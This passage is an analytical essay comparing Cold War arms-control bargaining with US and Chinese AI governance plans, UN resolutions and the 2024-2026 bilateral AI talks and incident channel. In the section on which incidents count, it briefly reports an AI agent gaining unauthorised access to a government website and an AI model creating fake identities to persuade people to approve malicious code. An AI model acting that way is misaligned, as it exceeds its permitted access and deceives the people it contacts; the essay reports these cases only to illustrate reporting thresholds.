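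The sequence fits the theory, but it is a single case with several weaknesses. The three leaders had arranged the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so his speech can't have caused them. The gestures also required little sacrifice, as Etzioni recognised. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests only the previous November. The exchange was already slowing down when Kennedy died that autumn, so we don't know whether it could have led to larger concessions.

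Other governments have taken such steps and got nothing back. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. He kept it up until February 1987. Reagan's officials replied that Moscow had waited until it had finished a new generation of warheads, that the United States still had warheads to test, and that nobody could verify a halt. To address the concern about verification, Gorbachev let a private American group install seismometers at the main Soviet test site. Reagan still refused. Von Hippel, who helped arrange the project, traces a slower effect through Congress, which forced a moratorium on President Bush in 1992, seven years after Gorbachev's offer and after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

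A government can match a rival's step more easily than it can accept a proposed treaty, because it only has to do something comparable on its own authority. It can choose the amount, describe the decision as its own, and reverse it if the other side cheats. To accept a treaty, it has to agree to the whole text, including its rival's definitions and any joker clause, and often has to get it through a legislature. Reactive devaluation should also matter less with a matched step, since the government doesn't have to trust its rival's wording.

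But a government can present a one-sided plan as a unilateral step. When Moscow announced its test halt in March 1958, the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans could match the halt only by cancelling a series they were about to start. Brezhnev's later freeze on missiles in Europe had the same fault. Bush's announcement was easier to match because the Soviet army and navy had the same kinds of weapons as the American forces. Kennedy's was easier still, because any country with the right instruments could check whether the others were keeping to it, and he would have lost little if they had not.

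### What the rescues cost

The test ban succeeded because its negotiators removed the part that required inspectors. It sharply reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public most. It did not stop the development of new weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and conducted tests in the atmosphere. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and the US Senate has never approved it.

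Carter's opening proposal hurt SALT mostly by delaying it. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Carter had let go of the bird in his hand to chase the "wonderful bird of his dream". A treaty signed in 1977 or 1978 might have reached the Senate in a better year. The actual signing came six months before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its debate. But Moscow had also refused a quick treaty in March 1977, when it turned down Vance's smaller proposal, and the dispute over cruise missiles and the Backfire was already two years old. Carter's opening probably set the talks back some months and damaged trust a good deal, but it can't account for the whole delay.

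The final limits were modest. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* calculated that the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300 missiles and bombers, some of them old, while the United States could add a few. Both governments said they would observe the unratified treaty, and they mostly did until Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

The withdrawals of 1991 were the fastest and probably the largest of these results, and they are the hardest to check. Neither president had made a legal commitment or promised to exchange lists of weapons or admit inspectors. American officials later complained that Russia had not destroyed everything Gorbachev had said it would. Russian officials answered that the announcements had been acts of goodwill, not obligations. In 2013 von Hippel wrote that Russia was believed to keep about 2,000 short-range warheads in central storage.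 Outsiders have to estimate the number because Russia has never had to declare it.

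## Competing American and Chinese plans for governing AI

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States and China each published several plans for governing artificial intelligence. They addressed most of these plans to other countries, whereas in 1946 Baruch and Gromyko each asked the other's government to sign an agreement. None of the AI plans would limit what the United States or China may build. They are opening proposals in a looser sense, because each sets out who should discuss AI, where, and on what terms.

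| Plan | Stated aim | Main audience | Forum | Hardest part for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US declaration on military AI, February 2023** | Responsible use of AI by armed forces | Allies and other militaries | Meetings of the governments that endorse it | Joining a process that Washington designed |
| **China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023** | Equal rights to develop AI, under human control | Developing countries | A new institution under the UN | Condemning export controls |
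| **US-led UN resolution, March 2024** | Safe civilian AI that helps poorer countries develop | All UN members | General Assembly | Human rights language |
| **China-led UN resolution, July 2024** | Helping developing countries build up their AI skills | Mainly developing countries | General Assembly | A call for non-discrimination in business |
| **America's AI Action Plan, July 2025** | Keeping the American lead and exporting American AI | American industry and allies | None; Washington acts with chosen partners | Chip controls aimed at China |
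| **China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025** | Sharing AI and coordinating the rules for it | Developing countries | The UN, plus a new organisation in Shanghai | Joining a body that China founded and hosts |

### A declaration for armies and an initiative for developing countries

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and revised the text later that year. By March 2024, 54 governments had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China was not one of them.

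The declaration asks governments to have senior officials oversee the most consequential military AI, test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain the wording paragraph by paragraph. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and he and Jenks wrote partly to promote it. They stress that it adds nothing to any country's legal obligations. The declaration also has no provisions for verification. One measure says that a country's defence staff should be able to audit its military AI, but Steene and Jenks note that this gives outsiders no right to do so.

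None of these measures would obviously have forced China to give up a weapon, so their origin was more likely the obstacle. The measure on bias is based on the Pentagon's ethical principles and closely resembles one of NATO's. Steene and Jenks cite a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons as an example of the measure on senior officials. Governments that endorsed the declaration would refine it in working groups with chairs from Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. China would have been a latecomer to a process that its main rival had set up.

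The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington left this out of the November version, but a year later the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed much the same principle. Beijing could evidently accept at least that idea as a joint statement instead of an American text open for signature.

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China then submitted it to the UN in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. In the initiative's only sentence on military AI, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Much of the rest concerns safety and access. China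 says governments should test AI according to its level of risk and keep it under human control. It also says all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, developing countries should have more say in the rules, and the UN should discuss creating an institution to govern AI.

The Initiative also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. Washington had tightened controls on advanced chip sales to China the day before Xi's speech, and it could not have endorsed the Initiative without condemning its own policy.

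This demand meets some of the tests for a joker clause. The rest of the Initiative would work without it, and Beijing must have known that Washington would refuse. But China badly wanted the chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were still one of Xi's main requests three years later. It was probably a sincere demand that also appealed to other countries worried about losing access to technology.

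*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the Initiative a constructive approach to concerns that all countries share. The remarks also say the Initiative "drew up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making", which is a fairly open bid to control the agenda.

### Why both UN resolutions passed in 2024

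The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) began as an American draft, which 55 countries submitted on 11 March. The Assembly adopted it ten days later without a vote. China was not among the first sponsors but added its name before the adoption. On 25 June China and 27 other countries submitted a draft of the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also by consensus and with American support.

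The original sponsor lists for the American and Chinese resolutions had only four countries in common: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia. The American list included most of Washington's European allies, while the Chinese list included Cuba, Iran and Venezuela. The Chinese resolution had more than 140 sponsors by the day it was adopted, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), even though the original lists looked like the beginnings of two rival blocs.

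Neither government had to give up much to support the other's text. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind members, and the wording was mild even by UN standards. The American text covers only non-military AI. It mostly "encourages" governments to act, and lets them follow their own priorities and systems of regulation. It sets no deadlines, commits no government to a specific amount of funding, and creates no body to monitor compliance.

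The passage on human rights was probably the most awkward for China. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. But each government decides for itself which of its systems comply, so China could support the passage without admitting that it applied to any of its own.

For the United States, the equivalent problem was technology transfer. Developing countries wanted access to AI, and China's resolution encourages governments to provide it. But under the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, transfers are to take place "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that the American resolution had already used several times. If a country asks Washington for advanced chips and Washington refuses, the two have not agreed on terms, so the refusal is consistent with the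 resolution. China's resolution also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Beijing could cite this against American chip controls, and Washington could reply that controls for national security are not discrimination, whereas the Initiative's attack on coercive measures had not allowed for such a reply.

The drafting probably helped too. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American delegate said her country had engaged with more than 120 others on the text, which means much of the bargaining happened before the vote. China waited until the Assembly had adopted the American resolution, then chose a narrower subject and reused the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American text "more general" and said that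 his own focused on building capacity. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* quotes him as "very appreciative" of the American role. A government could support both texts without contradicting itself, so they were not quite rival proposals.

Each government also came away with a resolution of its own to show developing countries. Refusing the other's text would have annoyed those countries and gained nothing. Little else had changed. In the same appearance, Fu strongly criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June, four days before China submitted its draft, to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. The two governments had agreed only on subjects where neither needed anything from the other. In December 1946 the American and Soviet governments had likewise agreed on a general disarmament resolution while their atomic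 plans remained deadlocked.

### The vote of November 2026

Two years later, mild wording was no longer enough to win consensus. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved another draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected.

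Russia wrote a UN resolution on AI. According to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a Russian state media report, the resolution declares that AI should not become the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies, and calls for wider access for developing countries. Like the American resolution of 2024, it leaves out military uses. A Russian diplomat said his government had tried to keep it non-political and would press the full General Assembly to adopt it in December.

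Binding force can't explain the difference in outcome, because no Assembly resolution on AI was binding. Europeans found Russia a much less acceptable sponsor than China had been, and a complaint about "a few" countries and companies plainly refers to the United States. The American position had also hardened. Roytburg reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. It is difficult to say which of these mattered most, but the European objections suggest that Trump's policy was not the only cause.

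### The two action plans of July 2025

The American and Chinese plans of 2025 had much less in common than the resolutions. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July, called for faster innovation at home, more data centres and power stations, and a foreign policy of exporting American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. It also told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, on the grounds that many of them favoured burdensome rules or had let Chinese companies shape technical standards.

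Three days later, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. In it, China treated the UN as the main channel for governing AI and promised help with infrastructure, training and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference.

Both governments had set their timetables in advance, so the closeness of the dates doesn't show that the Chinese plan was a reply to the American one. Trump had ordered his plan in January with a deadline of 180 days, and the Shanghai conference usually takes place in July. The American plan was also mostly domestic policy. It offered foreign governments American technology to buy, while the Chinese plan invited them to join in international cooperation.

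### American AI exports

Trump started the exports programme with an executive order he signed on the day the American plan was released. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reported in July 2026 that industry had submitted 78 applications, about three times as many as officials had expected. David Fogel of the Commerce Department called it "a race America has to win".

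On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups of companies in the programme, which is now called American SI Exports because the administration has renamed AI "Super Intelligence". According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, which American diplomats present to foreign governments as part of a "menu". A package that a buyer chooses gets faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. On 30 November the programme was due to open to companies that want approval for a single deal without the full package.

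Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the programme by saying that the United States was the global leader in "trusted" AI. American scholars have been less sure that it changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. By that standard, success should be measured by whether countries buy American AI when they would otherwise have bought Chinese AI, rather than by the number of packages.

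The day before it named the 33 groups, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters will also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American-owned companies that meet certain reporting requirements. The bureau says chips sold in those five countries are more likely to end up elsewhere.

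The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, while stopping uses that threaten US security. These aims are compatible, but a foreign government may well notice that the United States decides which purposes are legitimate, and can change that decision after a data centre using the technology has been built.

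### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no limits on AI that members would have to observe.

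Xi said that China had created the organisation to answer the call of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries). In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He also said that every nation needed a seat at the table. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 of 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major initiatives on governing AI.

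As of late 2026 the organisation has founders and a headquarters but little visible record of work. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy has joined. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan argued that governments should not use safety rules as "instruments of denial of technology". This argument is close to the complaint in China's Initiative, though the organisation had not adopted it as a position.

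Indonesia is both a founder of the Shanghai organisation and one of the five countries covered by the new American chip rule. Its membership has neither shut it out of the American market nor exempted it from American controls. The other four countries, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, face the same licence requirement, so the rule is weak evidence that Washington is punishing countries for joining the organisation. Most developing countries have good reason to take Chinese models, American chips and training courses from any provider, and neither plan yet forces them to choose.

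### Who would set the agenda

If the American declaration became the basis for talks, the parties would discuss how militaries should manage their own AI, starting from measures close to Pentagon practice. Chip controls would not come up. If China's Initiative became the basis, chip controls would come up early, military AI would get little attention, and the talks would take place at the UN, where developing countries are the majority. Each government would therefore begin with the subject on which it could ask for the most while conceding little itself.

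The best reason to base talks on the 2024 resolutions may be that neither government would gain much advantage over the other by starting there. The resolutions also give both governments an agreed vocabulary and some agreed subjects, such as testing and the reporting of AI incidents. But they leave out military AI and contain nothing definite about chips, so negotiators would have to add the two hardest subjects themselves.

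The United States and China can also set the terms without negotiating. A ministry that buys a complete American package gets American models and security along with the chips, and will probably find it easier to adopt American standards later. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States would build "U.S. values" into AI practice and "roll those out to the world". The Fudan analysts read this as an ambition to compete over norms. They also observe that when developers abroad adopt Chinese open-source models, the Chinese tools and cloud services underneath may spread with them. The Chinese approach is cheaper for users and easier to copy without China's permission, but it also creates habits that a later treaty would have to work around.

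American and Chinese explanations differ most over how the chip controls relate to safety. Bessent says that Washington can discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and he wants the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. On this view, the controls make talks possible by protecting that lead. The Fudan analysts call chips the most easily verified test of either side's sincerity. They say China is willing to discuss safety but is unlikely to accept chips on conditions that Washington alone sets, because doing so would recognise American authority over the supply chain.

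This could easily become another dispute over sequence. Washington would want safety commitments while keeping its controls, and Beijing would want the controls eased as evidence that the safety talks are not a way to hold it back. As with inspection and disarmament in 1946, each government could sincerely believe that the other was asking it to go first.

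## The official US-China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China began official talks on AI while both were publishing AI plans for the rest of the world. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at a summit in California in November 2023. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

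### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy for new technologies, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the agencies in charge of science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

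The Americans wanted to compare how each government judged and managed the dangers of advanced AI. They ruled out joint research and told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over the policies that protected American technology, mainly the controls on chip exports. But the Chinese delegation cared most about those controls, which Washington had imposed in October 2022 and tightened a year later. The controls limited the computing power that Chinese companies could buy to train their models.

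Chhabra and Center could only listen to complaints about the controls, because they had no mandate to relax them. Yang managed relations with the United States as a whole, and he was probably not the best person to answer detailed questions about testing models.

Both governments called the talks constructive, but they published separate accounts. The White House said the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, Yang's delegation took a stern position on American restrictions and argued for the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Neither side had proposed draft terms for an agreement, so rival proposals can't explain why the meeting achieved so little. The delegations disagreed about the agenda, and each wanted to discuss the subject on which it had the most to ask for.

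### The pledge on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower question when they affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that armed forces should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, a phrase from China's 2023 initiative.

The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear pledge in 2022. Newspapers expected Xi to join it at the California summit, but he did not. In May 2024 an American arms control official publicly invited China and Russia to make similar statements. Two months later China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan, so the leaders' own advisers presumably arranged the pledge. Each government then included the sentence in its own account of the Lima meeting.

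This looks much like a reciprocated step, and an easy one. As far as anyone knows, neither government wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, so neither had to give anything up. The pledge has no verification provisions and does not define control. A country would arguably satisfy it even if its president had only five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation, or if it used AI to decide whether an attack was under way, as long as a human gave the final order.

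### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Iklé would have called this insight a side effect of the talks, and the prospect of Washington gaining it gives Chinese delegates a reason to say less.

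By mid-September the agreement had produced little. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders discussed guardrails in May without signing anything, and that chips with export licences were still not moving. On 7 September, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether AI talks might take place within weeks, and it said only that the two sides were in contact, according to 邵 and 冯 (2026) in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

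Meanwhile, limiting AI had become suspect in both capitals. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit the American AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. The heads of several AI companies then called for stricter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

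Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. These reactions resemble reactive devaluation, except that neither government had written the proposal.

On 20 September, four days before Xi's talks with Trump at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists an agenda that included AI, a trade truce that was about to expire, and Chinese supplies of critical minerals. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US Treasury chief says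 meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and national security officials had handled the Geneva meeting in 2024, but by 2026 trade negotiators were handling the subject. This has advantages because Bessent and He meet often, have their leaders' attention, and can trade a concession on AI for one on minerals. But a dispute over soybeans could also delay talks on dangerous models, and trade negotiators need specialists to help them identify which models are dangerous.

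### Two announcements of one agreement

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account of his talks with Trump, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed continuing the AI dialogue and working together to prevent misuse. The White House announced the results late on the last evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version about six hours later in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and China's State Council published an English text the same day. Each official text describes the dialogue and the incident channel in only three sentences.

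| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
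| **Incident channel** | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The sentences come in the same order and use mostly the same words, so officials almost certainly agreed on the wording and then adapted it. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York meeting was the first, and both describe the incident channel as still to be set up.

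The most visible difference is the name used for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the administration's term for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text does not use the term. Xi may have agreed to it in conversation, or may not have objected when Trump used it, but Chinese officials continued to say "AI".

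Separate texts let both governments avoid arguing about the name. Trump could tell Americans that he had persuaded Xi to adopt his term, and Xi did not have to use it in public. A joint document would have needed one name and perhaps a definition, which officials could have spent weeks negotiating. The two governments also had no treaty to ratify, so no legislature could object to the wording.

The disadvantage is that the governments have no single agreed text to appeal to if they later disagree. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. An American official who wanted to keep quiet about an accident could say that the system involved was not superintelligent, so the channel did not cover it. The White House announcement is evidence against this narrow reading, because it reported that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".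 The Chinese text leaves even less room for it, because it refers simply to AI.

The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in late October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The difference mattered little in practice. Dean and Kuznetsov's misunderstanding about inspections in 1962 began with something just as small, but the AI negotiators had their main points in writing.

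### Whose approach it was

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik, the reporter said that China had favoured a broad, multilateral approach with ethical rules and human control, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new mechanism looked closer to the American approach.

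The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, and he called the bilateral dialogue part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China could accept a narrow arrangement with Washington without giving up its wider plans.

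The reporter was largely right about the form of the agreement. Berkowitz writes that in New York Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel, and the texts contain no ethical rules and no role for other countries. But Washington got no limit on Chinese AI, and China got no easier access to chips, which neither text mentions in its sentences on AI. The two governments reached agreement by leaving out the subjects they had clashed over in Geneva.

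### Which incidents count

Berkowitz notes that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left these points unclear and did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

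*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reports a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The post suggests starting with a shared scale of risks, because the two sides need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour means that people have seriously lost control of a model. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one side fails to report. The post also calls for more countries to have a voice.

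Two recent cases show how hard the first of these questions is. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both systems were American, and neither case obviously harmed China. Washington would therefore have had no reason to use the channel if it is only for emergencies that threaten the other country, but both cases would qualify if it is also meant for warning China about behaviour that Chinese models might soon show.

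It can also be unclear which country is responsible for an incident. If someone in Brazil downloaded a Chinese open-source model, altered it, and used it to attack a bank in New York, the Chinese developer might not know about the attack. Beijing could fairly say that it can't report what it hasn't seen, and Washington could fairly answer that the model came from China. The September texts do not assign responsibility in such a case.

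Some reporters compared the channel to the Cold War hot line. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hot line did not define an emergency either, but an annex specified the equipment and the cable route, and each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to report only in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A line for urgent messages can work without a list of emergencies because the leaders decide when to use it, but a duty to report needs a threshold, since officials will otherwise be inclined to treat an embarrassing accident as too small to mention.

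During the same visit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details. The part on the AI channel does not mention the armed forces, so it is unclear which channel an officer would use if, for example, an AI-guided drone strayed towards a foreign warship.

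### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A direct channel would let each side warn the other about serious incidents.

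This was more specific than the September texts. Both governments could discuss testing before release without revealing how their best models work, at least if they keep to general methods. But Bessent also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He described exchanges of information and did not propose any limit on what either country may build.

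Five days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Trump met Xi four days after that. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could test the limits of the improved relationship.

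The timing could have been meant to signal that safety talks would not get China access to chips. It could also have resulted from ordinary bureaucracy, since export rules take months to write and the department had its own deadlines. Either way, Beijing had good reason to resent the rule. Xi still went ahead with the meeting, which suggests that he valued the talks for other reasons, including trade and Taiwan.

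Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account has only this one sentence on AI and reports no reply from Trump on the subject. It also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

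Trump said afterwards that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, goes further, saying the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". This probably overstates the result, since the Chinese account mentions no such agreement. The summary also says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

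On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI. This is compatible with his willingness to discuss guardrails with China, since he had opposed international control of AI, not bilateral talks, since at least his UN speech in September. China wants both bilateral talks and international control, but has so far accepted bilateral talks on their own.

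### The November round and the G20

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the caption to a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the date. This is weak evidence that the round had not yet happened, because the caption may have been out of date. The column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

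Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation, or a discussion among their officials that day, as the next exchange. The September texts would allow this because they do not specify who must attend an exchange or how long it must last. A conversation between presidents would meet the schedule, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, who would have to settle the risk scale and reporting rules left unfinished in September.

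If the round took place, its agenda was probably close to what Bessent and the Chinese commentary had described, including model testing, human control and incident alerts. No public evidence shows that the two sides agreed on a threshold for alerts. There is too little evidence to call the round a failure or to assume that the incident channel works.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, as both governments announced in September. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The summit gives officials a date to work towards, though the trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, will also take up the leaders' time. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results. An AI agreement limited to the incident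 channel could also be an easy way to show results.

### The declaration by three nuclear powers

On the day Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin issued what they called a peace declaration. The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact.

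The declaration did not limit any weapons or mention negotiations for the three-way treaty Trump had wanted since his first term. Reuters reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said that disarmament needed action as well as rhetoric.

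China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Outside estimates in 2025 gave China about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. If all three countries cut their stockpiles by half, China would have about 300 warheads and the United States about 1,850, still roughly six times as many. The one-third cut that Vyshinsky proposed in 1948 would likewise have preserved a Soviet advantage.

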